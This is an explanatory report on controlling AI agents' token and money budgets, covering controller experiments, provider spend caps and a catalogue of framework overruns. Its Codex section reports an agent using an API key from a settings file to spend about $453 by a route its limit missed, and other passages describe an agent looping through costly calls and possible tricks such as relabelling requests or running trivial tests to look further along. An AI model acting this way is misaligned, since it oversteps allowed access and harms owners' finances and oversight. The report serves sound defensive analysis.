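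Ramp then told the controllers that about half of such runs succeed. This changed little, as expected, because the two choices are worth the same at p = 1/2. When Ramp instead gave them the true probability for each task, all six models made the right decision every time. The models could compare a probability with a threshold, but they could not reliably estimate the probability from the work itself.

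The last two columns show the results when the prompt included a short recommendation from "a colleague". A controller that always followed the advice would score 100% when the advice was right and zero when it was wrong, and five of the six controllers came fairly close to that. A warning that the advice might be mistaken helped only slightly. In one case, the agent had already written a patch for a bug in the web framework Django, and the patch later passed. Opus 4.6 approved the extension because the agent only had to run the test suite. Opus 4.7 estimated even odds, followed the advice to deny, and received the guaranteed half point.

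Moving the decision to another model therefore does not by itself make the decision sound. The separate controller has no incentive to finish the task, but its estimates may be no better than chance, and a sentence of bad advice can make them much worse. Ramp hid the agent's self-assessment, but the agent still produced everything else in the snapshot, from the edited files to the tests. An agent influenced by an outsider might run a few trivial tests to look further along than it was. Ramp did not try this, but the results with bad advice give little reason to expect the controllers to notice.

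A hard limit that the controller can't override restricts the damage. If a task starts with 50,000 tokens and the controller can grant only one extension of 50,000, a run can use at most 100,000 tokens, provided the meter also limits the last answer. The controller's judgement then affects how well the run uses the second 50,000, but not the owner's worst-case bill.

### How far the study can be trusted

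The study is a company article that has not been peer reviewed, and Ramp has a commercial interest in its finding that companies need spending controls outside the agent. The article opens by reporting that Ramp customers' spending on AI tokens has grown thirteenfold since January 2025. Ramp lists many robustness checks, including other coding models, reworded prompts and different payoffs, but gives no figures for them. It also doesn't say how many decisions the 97% and the 79% are based on, so readers can't calculate how precise those percentages are.

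Ramp's accuracy table conflicts with its statement that four of the six controllers, given only the snapshot, "chose to approve in almost every case". A model that did so would be right on nearly all the runs that would succeed and wrong on nearly all those that would fail. In the table, GPT-5.4 was right on 58% of the first group and 40% of the second, which means it approved 59 of the 100 runs. The same calculation gives between 53 and 56 approvals for each of the other five models. The text may describe an earlier version of the experiment, or the table may contain an error.

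Overall accuracy is low under either explanation, since approving everything would also score 50%. But the right correction depends on the cause of the errors. If the controllers were too optimistic, requiring a higher probability before approval would help. If their estimates were mostly noise, as the table suggests, a stricter threshold would refuse more good runs along with the bad ones.

Academic work gives some independent support for the view that models misjudge how much more a task needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on tasks without a budget. They then replayed each run to the same model, stopping after every turn to ask how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. On software bugs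 from SWE-bench, the best model's range contained the true figure 44% of the time.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that ended without a solution, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after they had spent 60% of the budget. This is a bigger problem for a controller that relies on the agent's forecast than for a plain counter, which needs no forecast.

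Other studies have found agents exceeding budgets stated in their instructions. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products within a token budget. Some used up the budget before submitting anything good. When the experimenters kept the stated budget but no longer ended runs that exceeded it, some of those agents produced substantially better results. Others had failed for reasons unrelated to the budget. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded a token budget written into the prompt, particularly a tight one, and conclude that prompting alone cannot enforce a limit.

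### The case for letting agents plan

The case for giving agents more say over their budgets is that they know more about the task. Whoever set the 50,000-token limit had not studied the bug. By the time the agent has used 48,000 tokens, it may have found the cause and written the patch, with only the tests left to run. Stopping it then wastes those 48,000 tokens to save a few thousand. This happened with the Django bug, when an approver followed the wrong advice and discarded the work.

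Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues more broadly that agents should reason about their budgets. An ordinary program fails when it hits its memory limit, but an agent that notices its budget shrinking could choose a simpler method, accept a rougher result or negotiate for more. Foster also thinks the right budget depends on the value of the goal, which a fixed ceiling doesn't take into account. A shop might reasonably spend more on investigating a $2,000 complaint than a $5 one, and the agent reading the complaints is the first to know how much money is at stake in each.

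Some experiments show that information about a budget can improve an agent's work. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-research agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. Some agents also had a tracker, which began with advice on how to behave at different budget levels and then showed the amounts used and remaining after every tool call. The tracker raised accuracy by one to three percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set. For example, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6% on BrowseComp, a collection of hard research questions.

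In the same study, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the tracker at a limit of ten calls per tool raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and its spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question, an increase of about 30%. Without the tracker, the model needed a limit of 100 calls per tool to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents per question. The study reports a large saving based on this second comparison. Liu and colleagues explain that agents without a tracker don't know how much budget remains and often quit early because they think they have a good enough answer or are stuck.

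*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents pay attention to limits. It contains 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and the researchers ran six models at limits from the full time down to 1/128 of it. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of whatever time it was given, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost all the time they were given at every limit.

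Cole and colleagues then changed only how much time they told Opus 5.5 it had. When told eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher out of 100 on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run reached its limit. The number in the instructions had changed how the agent planned. This is close to the comparison missing for the AI Scientist, but it did not test whether the agent would tamper with a limit.

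Models still plan poorly even when they can see their budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems to solve on one shared budget. In the version with tools, the agent could see how many actions it had used and how many it had left, and the surrounding program blocked further problem-solving once it ran out. To measure how well a model divided its budget, Wang and colleagues compared its score with the score from the best division they could find afterwards, using the same model's results on each problem alone. No agent could be expected to match that reference, because it relies on hindsight.

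With a fifth of the actions it would normally use, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.80 of six abstract-reasoning problems, compared with 4.92 for the best division of those actions. It never substantively changed its strategy in response to new evidence in the runs with tools that the researchers examined. Four of the other models did so in roughly 40% to 60% of runs.

Outside rules about how to spend a budget didn't reliably help either. Wang and colleagues required agents to look at every problem once before spending more on any of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10 problems out of six, but Tencent's Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48 on abstract reasoning. An owner can set the total from outside without knowing anything about the problems, but dividing it well requires knowledge of each one, so the argument for leaving that choice to the agent is stronger.

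### Why a stated limit moved some agents and not others

Ramp's agents ignored a counter, while Opus 5.5 changed its work because of a single number. The studies differed in several ways, each of which could explain part of the difference in results.

The difference between the tasks probably matters most. A bug fix ends when the agent has edited the code, seen its tests pass and submitted, so it can't spend much less without skipping steps. The engineering tasks in OWE-Bench have no pass mark, so an agent could keep improving an aircraft indefinitely and has to choose when to stop. A stated deadline is one of the few things it can base that choice on.

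Ramp was also looking for thrift, whereas Liu and colleagues measured how well agents used an allowance. Much of the benefit they found came from agents doing more once they knew they could. Their tracker also suggested what to do at each budget level, while Ramp gave its agents a budget figure, a warning and later a penalty. An agent may need to know what it could do differently before a falling budget figure helps.

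Finally, Ramp's main agent was GPT-5.4, while Cole and colleagues used newer models. The newer models also varied in their response. GLM-5.3 worked the same hours and scored the same on the aircraft task whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen. If Ramp is right that agents lack the necessary training, developers can provide it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a prompt that gives the agent a total token budget and, after every step, reports how many tokens that step used and how many remain. The agent has to state how many tokens its next step will use and keep to that number.

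None of these studies ran Ramp's counter on open-ended engineering or Cole and colleagues' deadlines on small bug fixes, so it's impossible to say how much each difference contributed. The experiments by Liu, Cole and Wang and their colleagues all let the agent plan around the limit but not raise it. Their results support telling agents about their budgets, but not letting agents set them.

Telling the agent its time limit also has a drawback. If Fable 5.2 fills more than four fifths of any time it is given, an owner who sets a generous limit as a safety margin may end up paying for most of the margin. The owner could instead give the agent a smaller figure for planning and keep the hard limit above it. But a smaller figure can lower performance, since halving the time limit reduced Opus 5.5's scores by an average of 11 points across five of the engineering tasks.

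### Knowing, asking and granting

An operator can let an agent know its limit and ask for a higher one without letting it grant itself the increase.

Several products now let a model see how much of its budget remains. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows its Claude models a running countdown of tokens, covering their reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers. The model uses the countdown to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. Anthropic calls the budget "advisory" but also recommends the feature to developers who have a cost ceiling "to enforce", which could mislead a hurried reader. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, states more plainly in its programming reference that the task budget "does not enforce a hard cap", so a developer who wants one has to add it separately. Ye and Tan's design lets the agent check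 its usage at any time and also has the surrounding system end the run if it exceeds a limit.

Before the work starts, the agent can read the task and propose a budget, which the owner accepts or changes. This uses the agent's knowledge and leaves the decision to the owner, though the optimism that Lin and colleagues found suggests that many first proposals will be too low. Bounded Autonomy, discussed later, sets budgets in advance from measurements of earlier runs. The agent can also ask for more partway through. Ramp's agent was allowed to but never did, so the permission had no effect.

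Requests to stop early deserve more trust than requests for money. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the surrounding program ended a run as soon as the model declared success impossible, it would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs, depending on the model, but reduce the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A mistaken request to stop can lose a good result, but it can't overspend the budget. The rules for network reservations follow the same logic by always allowing reductions.

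Approval has to come from someone other than the agent, and the software has to enforce this. *Concordat* (2026) presents a programming framework in which a model can request certain steps, but only an approver supplied by the application can decide whether to allow them. When an agent passes work to a helper, the helper's token allowance comes out of the agent's own, so they can't both use the same tokens.

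An early version of Concordat accepted negative allowances. If an agent with 50,000 tokens had a helper that received minus 10,000, the agent would have ended up with 60,000, even though no approver had granted the increase. The next version rejects negative amounts.

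## The July 2026 Codex bill: a limit that covered one of two routes

On 19 July 2026 a coding agent ran up about $453 in charges on an account that its owner had not meant it to use. The agent could not raise its own limit, but it could buy the same kind of work by a second route that the limit did not cover. The owner, a developer, described the incident on OpenAI's public forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. The details are self-reported. OpenAI's staff replied that they were reviewing the case and closed the thread without confirming or disputing the details.

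### What the developer reported

The developer divided a large batch of images and videos for analysis among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which includes a limited amount of use. OpenAI also sells its models through an API, an interface that programs call directly, and charges for every token. The subscription and the API have separate bills and limits. Each session had written instructions to keep working until it finished its part of the batch. The instructions banned the ChatGPT website but did not mention the API, because the developer had no plan to use it.

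One session wrote programs that sent its work to the API, using a key from the settings file of the developer's own app. An API key identifies the account that the provider will charge. The programs could call either OpenAI's models or Google's Gemini, whose key was in the same file, and both companies charged for the work.

OpenAI's billing records showed 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens that day, or about 24 cents a request. OpenAI automatically charged the developer's card three times, for a total of $329.25, to top up the account. The July bill came to $812.47, although the developer had set a monthly limit of $600 with alerts at 80% and 100%. Google's share is unknown because the app used the same Gemini key for its normal work.

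The developer discovered all this on the billing page. Codex's log of its own requests did not include the API calls, because they came from separate programs that Codex had started.

The order of events is less certain than the post's title suggests. The developer said the session hit its subscription limit and then wrote the programs. But the line numbers cited from the transcript place the first program at the beginning and the limit message at the end, more than 4,400 lines later. Codex also draws on the subscription to generate text, so a session with no allowance left could hardly have written new code. The session may have hit an earlier limit that the excerpts leave out, but more likely it wrote the programs while it still had some allowance, and they could keep running after the allowance ran out. The developer's later replies fit this reading, as they describe the session stopping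 at the limit message.

The bill would be the same in either order, but the agent worked around a refusal only in the developer's version. In the other version, it may have picked the API because that is the usual way to process thousands of images.

### A limit on the subscription alone

The subscription limit did stop the session, and the developer saw a message to buy more credits or wait until 25 July. But the limit counted only usage through the subscription, so it did not provide complete mediation.

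Another forum user suggested that Codex ask for approval before it moves from the subscription to the API, and that each approval cover a fixed amount of money. The developer liked the fixed amount, since people soon learn to click through a plain yes-or-no question. But the developer pointed out that a question in Codex would not have stopped this bill, because programs written by the agent call the API without going through Codex.

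### A key that worked as permission to spend

A provider charges the account behind a valid key, whoever presents it. In the words of one forum reply, "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost". The provider can't tell from the key whether the request came from the app, the developer or an agent that read the settings file. Cloudflare (2026) describes the same difficulty at companies whose engineers share one key, where nobody can tell whose work caused a huge bill.

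The developer first reported that the key was in the agent's working folder, then corrected this. The key was in a settings file at the root of the project, several levels above the folder where the session ran. The agent used this file, and no file permission prevented it from doing so.

Forum users disagreed about who was at fault. One called it user error, comparing the keys to an unprotected treasure chest. Another had seen Codex try a second and third way of connecting to GitHub when the first was blocked, and found the habit useful. The developer agreed that it was probably the same habit, but noted that none of those connections costs money. It is sensible for an agent to stop and ask before it uses a route that does, but the agent has to recognise such a route, and a key in a settings file doesn't come with a price or a spending rule.

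### What the $600 setting did

On 19 July the $600 setting was probably only an alert. OpenAI's monthly cap for projects had been stricter when it was new in May 2024. That month the software developer Simon Willison (2024) copied the wording beside it in *OpenAI*, a short blog post: once a project passed the amount, later requests "will be rejected". In *Project limits not being respected*, another forum thread, a user later reported setting a $1 limit on a test project and easily exceeding it. The user said OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong.

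By spring 2026, customers disagreed about when OpenAI had stopped enforcing spending limits. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one user said enforcement had ended about a year earlier. Another said that limits had stopped several projects only five days before, but that a project had since spent $1,800 against a cap of $1,000. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists hard spend limits as a new feature on 22 July 2026, three days after the Codex charges.

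A monthly total for a whole organisation is a poor way to limit one agent for one day, and even a working $600 limit might have saved little. About $359 of the July bill came from other use. If all of that came before 19 July, an exact limit would have let the agent spend about $241. If it all came afterwards, the agent's $453 would have fitted under the limit, which would then have stopped the developer's own work later in the month after only $147.

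### Which remedy answers which fault

The Codex bill had three separate causes, and no single remedy deals fully with all of them.

| Remedy | The limit covered only the subscription | The key worked as permission to spend | The $600 setting only sent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys the agent cannot read | Closes the API route | Takes the permission away | Leaves it as it was |
| A budget for each key | Leaves the route open, up to the budget | Puts a price on the permission | Helps only if the budget is a hard limit |
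| A hard limit at the provider | Caps that provider's API | Leaves the permission in place up to the limit | Fixes it |
| An instruction not to spend | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | Leaves it as it was |

Keeping the keys out of reach is the most thorough remedy for an agent that should not spend money. The developer commented out the keys, searched for other copies and replaced the keys with new ones. Commenting out a key stops the app from loading it, but an agent that opens the file can still read it, so moving the key elsewhere is safer. Another forum user recommended running agents under a separate user account, so that the operating system denies them access to other files.

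Providers can also make a stolen or borrowed key less useful. OpenAI lets customers restrict a project to a list of network addresses. If the app had run on a server and its key had worked only from there, the agent could not have used the key on the developer's computer. In May 2026, OpenAI also introduced a scheme that gives a trusted program short-lived access after it proves its identity, so nobody has to store a permanent key in a file where an agent could find it. An agent able to run as that program could still get access.

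Some agents do need to buy things, and for them a separate budget makes more sense. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, every key belongs to a project, and each project can have its own spending limit, so a developer can create a project for the agent with a $20 hard limit. Ordinary members of the project can create more keys, but these draw on the same $20. Only an organisation owner can create a new project, and only owners of the project or the organisation can change its limit, so the agent must not have an owner's credentials.

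A hard limit at the provider applies to any program that calls the API, including programs the agent wrote and never logged, but it covers only that provider. The Codex session's programs could switch to Gemini, so a limit at OpenAI alone might have moved the rest of the work to Google. The developer would have needed a limit at each company or a way to keep both keys from the agent.

The developer now also gives agents a written rule to make no paid calls and to stop when they reach a usage limit. The developer believes this rule would have prevented the incident, and that may well be right, since the agent broke no instruction about the API. But a written rule has to anticipate every way the agent could spend money, and the original list of prohibitions did not cover the API. The rule also works only if the agent follows it. The developer had used another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude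 Code, for years, had always seen it ask before spending money, and expected Codex to do the same.

### What providers' limits do at the threshold

Until recently, many cloud customers could get only a warning. Google Cloud has acknowledged that conventional cost tools alert managers but don't enforce anything, and that companies had built their own cut-offs, some as drastic as removing the payment method from an account. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a budget feature that it describes in terms of alerts. New customers who wanted to stop resources automatically could install an open-source add-on that AWS offered.

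Both companies launched stricter limits in 2026. Google Cloud announced its spend caps in public preview on 28 July (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). AWS announced its own on 16 September and is still releasing them to a limited number of customers.

The table shows what five providers' controls do, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Cloudflare's *Spend limits* and AWS's guide to creating a limit. Cloudflare's limits are part of its AI Gateway, which passes requests from a customer's programs to AI providers.

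| Control | At the threshold | Delay or overshoot | How use resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Notifies; use continues | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses requests | Not instant; spending can end slightly over | Next month, or when someone with permission raises or removes it |
| Anthropic's cap for each customer tier | Pauses API use | None stated | Next month, or when Anthropic grants a higher cap |
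| A customer's own limit at Anthropic | Refuses requests | None stated | On a stated date, or when the customer raises or removes it |
| AWS spend limit | Pauses the project and stops its resources | None stated | When the project's owner raises it |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses new use of one service in one project | Within minutes for AI services; requests under way finish | Next month, or when someone with permission lifts it |
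| Cloudflare spend limit | Refuses requests, or switches to a cheaper model | Simultaneous requests can exceed it | When the budget period resets |

OpenAI's alert and hard limit use the same monthly figure. If a customer enters $600, it becomes a hard limit only if they also switch on enforcement. The developer complained that a spending limit should either stop use or be labeled "advisory". OpenAI's documentation now makes the distinction clear, but a hurried customer could still miss the switch.

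The cost of a delay depends on how fast the agent spends. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for the caps in AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, and says that users pay for any overrun. One of the Codex batches ran for 65 minutes. Even if the whole $453 had been spent in that batch, a ten-minute delay would have let through only about $70. The article also mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100. Overruns of this size are tolerable on a limit of $5,000 but not on one of $20. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to pay.

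Cloudflare's AI Gateway can overshoot a budget because it checks the total before forwarding a request but adds the request's cost only after the request finishes, and it reserves none of the budget in between. Many requests sent at once can therefore all pass the check, as with the agent that started five calls on a nearly spent budget. Agent software often has the same flaw, as the next section shows.

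"Pause" also means different things at different providers. Google Cloud's cap blocks new requests to a service but leaves data and stored resources in place, and the customer keeps paying any fixed charges for them. The Japanese company G-gen tested caps of ¥100 and reported in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* that warnings arrived at 50% and 80% and that Google paused the service at 100%. At AWS, reaching the limit stops everything in the project, and AWS permanently deletes the project's data if the owner does nothing for 90 days.

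AWS offers optional controls that act earlier. About four days before a project would reach its limit, one of them can "pause" whatever costs the most. If that is reserved capacity for a customised AI model, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model's trained weights, so the customer has to train the model again.

### Ways around the new limits

In Google Cloud, lifting a cap is different from raising it. Lifting a cap that has taken effect restores the service with one click, but the cap will not trigger again that month unless someone also sets a higher amount. A user who wants $50 more and only lifts the cap has no limit until the end of the month. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its caps and restarts anything they had paused. Anyone checking whether an agent can raise its limit therefore also has to check whether it can move the project, much as Saltzer and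 Schroeder's inspector had to check who could change the list of people with access.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway can give each agent its own budget, based on a label that the customer's program attaches to every request. The gateway accepts any label and gives each new one a fresh budget, so an agent that writes its own requests could change its label whenever its budget ran out. An overall limit on the gateway would still cap the agent's spending, because it counts all labels together. In June 2026, Cloudflare was also testing verified identities for people and agents, so that it would not have to trust senders to label their requests honestly.

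Anthropic's customers can divide their organisation into workspaces with separate spending limits. The default workspace's limit may not count or stop some kinds of use, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents and some use of Claude Code, though the organisation's limit covers them. This is a documented example of the Codex problem, in which a limit that looks complete leaves out some of the ways to spend money.

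### Should a hard cap be the default?

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, published on 3 October 2026, Willison (2026) argued that services that charge by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customers choose otherwise. Coding agents have made it much easier to create software that calls paid services or rents computing power, so more people will run programs that can run up a bill. If a warning email arrives at midnight while the customer is asleep, a runaway program may spend hundreds or thousands of dollars more by morning.

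The main objection is that a cap can take a working service offline. A shop's website may cost more to run on its busiest day because more people are buying, and a cap would then close the shop when it has the most customers. *The Sky’s the Limit* (2023), an earlier debate about restrictions on AWS spending, lists such surges among the drawbacks and adds that businesses might underuse the service to stay clear of the limit. AWS calls reaching a limit disruptive and recommends its limits mainly for experiments and learning. It considers them suitable for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

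Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and that the rest could tick a prominent box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges. He offers no survey for the first claim, and it won't hold for a company that loses more than $10,000 in an hour offline. But such a company has staff who can find the checkbox, while a beginner may not know that a bill can grow without limit. A default mostly affects people who never look at the setting, and they are the least able to pay a large bill.

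He does assume that the only consequence of reaching a cap is some errors. AWS's 90-day deletion rule makes the consequences worse for a neglected project. A default set too low would also interrupt ordinary work, so AWS sets a minimum limit, which is the larger of $20 and a conservative estimate of the customer's likely spending. The estimate takes account of the previous month's spending, and a high total that month becomes the minimum. An owner who sets a first limit just after a runaway bill may therefore be unable to set it much below that bill.

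The new limits from OpenAI, Google Cloud and AWS all require the customer to turn them on, so none is the default that Willison wants. Anthropic comes closer because its caps apply automatically. They are $500 a month for its Start tier, $1,000 for the next and $200,000 for the one after that, though the last would do little to protect a small firm. OpenAI also assigns each organisation a monthly maximum, separate from any limit the customer sets.

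Much of the dispute depends on the assumption that a cap must either stop a whole account or leave all of it running. With limits on individual projects and services, an owner can restrict experiments more tightly than a live app. Since OpenAI added hard limits after the Codex charges, a developer can put a $20 hard limit on the agent's project and only an alert on the app's project. The agent then stops at about $20 and the app stays online, as long as the agent cannot read the app's keys.

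## Sixty-three budget overruns in agent software

An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported the case. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) cites it to show that weak controls can cause damage without an attacker.

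The charges averaged about $3.30 a call and more than $800 a minute. Even if an alert had reached the owner at once, taking ten minutes to stop the agent would have cost over $8,000. If the calls came at a steady pace, a hard limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent within a minute, after about $670 in charges.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that runs agents, adds details credited to the same report. The agent was reconciling a financial firm's ledger and could write directly to the firm's billing databases. When a formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted empty value, the agent kept trying to correct it. Churchill recommends that a separate check apply a spending limit and a rate limit before each paid call, and that such an agent be allowed only to propose corrections. The firm would have needed both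 the limits and the restriction, because the first 200 calls, within the limits, could still have damaged the ledger.

### How Khan collected the cases

One firm's accident doesn't show whether other agent software has the same weakness. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, looked for overruns in 21 agent frameworks, which are ready-made code that developers use to build agents. Khan searched the frameworks' public fault reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", examined 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 are overruns that users reported and Khan counts as confirmed. The rest are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

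Khan sorts all 110 entries by what went wrong. The largest group, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks, is retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step, as the accounting agent did. Another 22 entries concern software that didn't show costs properly. In 13 entries, the text sent to the model kept growing. Many agents resend their whole history at every step, so if each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps use 55,000 tokens and a hundred steps use about 5 million. Another 12 entries concern frameworks with no working budget feature, and 11 concern agents that overspent by passing work to sub-agents.

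Most of the amounts are small compared with the accounting agent's bill. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation to make room for more. A second entry about Claude Code describes the same fault and refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, from a single user.

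Other cases show how a limit can exist and still fail. In the framework Mastra, a component that used a second model to observe the agent sent that model up to 2 million tokens in one call, which an action cap would have counted as a single call. In another Mastra case, a token limiter did not run on every pass through the agent's loop, which breaks Anderson's rule that a checkpoint must always be invoked. Limits can also stop legitimate work. An example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, another framework, failed because it exceeded the framework's own default token limit.

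Khan notes that maintainers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but in every case somebody had already paid. The second point is weaker evidence than it seems, because a catalogue of overruns leaves out the ones that software prevented.

### How much the counts can support

Khan chose projects partly because they offered a budget setting or had complaints about cost, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. It also covers only English-language reports from popular public projects. To check whether the search had created the pattern, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without first looking for cost complaints, and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. But one person judged all of those reports, and a popular project with thousands of bug reports will probably have a few about cost. The catalogue holds 18 cases from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 52 from 2025.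 Khan does not conclude that the problem is getting worse, because the number of agent projects grew over the same years.

Two people independently labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Their agreement was high, at 0.837. Of the 110 entries, 82 carry one of the two bug labels, but the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping that Khan made. The raters' agreement therefore supports the labels more directly than that figure.

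When the raters sorted entries by what had gone wrong, their agreement fell to a moderate kappa of 0.44. A retry loop also makes the history grow, so one incident can reasonably fit two groups. The 27 retry loops and 11 delegation cases are best taken as rough counts. The catalogue gives good evidence that these faults recur in independently written software, which is all Khan claims.

### Limits that count steps, or count money too late

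Khan also tested controls that developers already use, on a retry loop modelled on one of the reported incidents and capped at two cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks, limited the number of steps or turns. Two other tools tracked spending: a small cost-counting add-on and LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs call many providers' models. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's own program, which reserves the money before each call, never exceeded it.

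The step limits failed because some steps cost more than others. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, spending on one provider's model reached nearly 14 times the cap under step limits. Their makers didn't design them to limit spending, but Khan includes them because developers often use them that way.

The two money trackers failed for a different reason. They checked the total only after each call, so the last call could overshoot the cap. The overshoot matters most when a single call can be very large, as in the Mastra case.

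### Three sub-agents and the same two dollars

The delegation cases involve a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice. Suppose a task has a $10 cap and has spent $8. The main agent starts three sub-agents at the same moment, and the program does the following for each of them:

1. It reads the shared total and finds $2 left, so it allows a call that may cost $2.
2. It sends the call and waits for the model's answer.
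3. It adds the cost to the total.

While the program waits for the first sub-agent's answer, it carries out step 1 for the other two. No new spending is on record yet, so all three checks show $2 left. Each sub-agent spends $2, and the total reaches $14. Every check was correct when the program made it. With n sub-agents, the overspend can reach n − 1 times the money that was left.

The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. The first reserves the $2, and the program refuses the other two because nothing is left. Alternatively, the main agent can divide the $2 among the three in advance.

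Khan compared these designs by making real calls to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with three sub-agents and 30 runs of each version. A normal call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the versions that reserved money set aside 31 thousandths.

| Version | Cap | Sub-agents allowed to run | Spent per run | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
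| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets that the program can't copy | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| The same, with a higher cap | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs are effectively one demonstration repeated. The difference between 30 and 0 is therefore weak evidence of how often the fault occurs in practice, but it does show that the fault follows from the order of the steps. In a separate set of 160 runs with more varied answers, Khan's program never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call.

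The versions that kept to the cap of 60 also did less work. The lock let only one sub-agent run. Two would have used 46, but each call must reserve 31, and two reservations come to 62. Dividing the budget gave each sub-agent 20, too little to reserve 31, so none ran. Sharing one locked budget makes better use of a small sum, but dividing it guarantees that one sub-agent can't use up the others' shares.

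The unlocked version would have passed a test with a cap of 100, since three calls cost only 69. A developer who tests the software with a generous budget will not see the fault, which will appear later when money is short.

### A budget that cannot be copied

Most programs store a balance as a number, which they can copy freely. The three sub-agents that each found $2 had copies of the same number. Khan's budget works more like a banknote, because whoever hands it over no longer has it.

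Khan wrote the program in Rust. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program that can run, tracks which part of the program owns each value. In Khan's design, spending from a budget uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one. Splitting a $2 budget might produce pieces worth 70, 70 and 60 cents, after which the original no longer exists. If a developer's code gives one budget to two sub-agents, the compiler reports an error and will not build the program. Khan wrote three versions of the faulty design, one that shared a budget, one that copied it and one that used it again after a split, and the compiler rejected them all.

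A program can lose a budget by accident, but that only lowers the spending. The program still enforces the cap with ordinary arithmetic as it runs, so the special type doesn't make the cap any stricter. The type does prevent developers from forgetting the lock, which matters because a single function that spends money without locking the balance brings the error back.

Khan found no benefit for a single agent that makes one call at a time. A four-line counter that estimated costs the same way also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. Such an agent doesn't need a lock, because nothing else can spend the balance between the check and the call.

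The method also has little use in existing software, because none of the 21 frameworks is written in Rust and most reported incidents come from Python projects. It does not enforce a budget from outside the agent's control either, because the compiler checks the developers' code before release. An agent that can run commands and read an API key can write a new program without a budget, as the Codex session did. Khan acknowledges that code outside the protected program can always bypass it. The design protects an owner against programming mistakes, but protection against the agent still requires a hard limit at the provider or a gateway.

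### What it costs to reserve enough

Reservation works only if the meter sets aside at least as much as the call will cost. The answer's maximum length is a setting, but the program has to estimate how many tokens the provider will charge for the request. Khan's default method estimates this from the request's length in bytes. It doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models because, in the worst case Khan observed, the provider counted 1.88 times as many tokens as the undoubled estimate for a request that described complicated tools.

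Khan says the resulting reservations are four to six times the actual cost. The average over 5,190 calls was 6.2 times, but the median was 2.5, so a minority of very large overestimates pulls the average up. Khan gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each. It spends $500 a day but has to reserve $3,000. The company needs the extra cash only if it has to pay its provider in advance. Otherwise, the reservation is just an entry in its own books.

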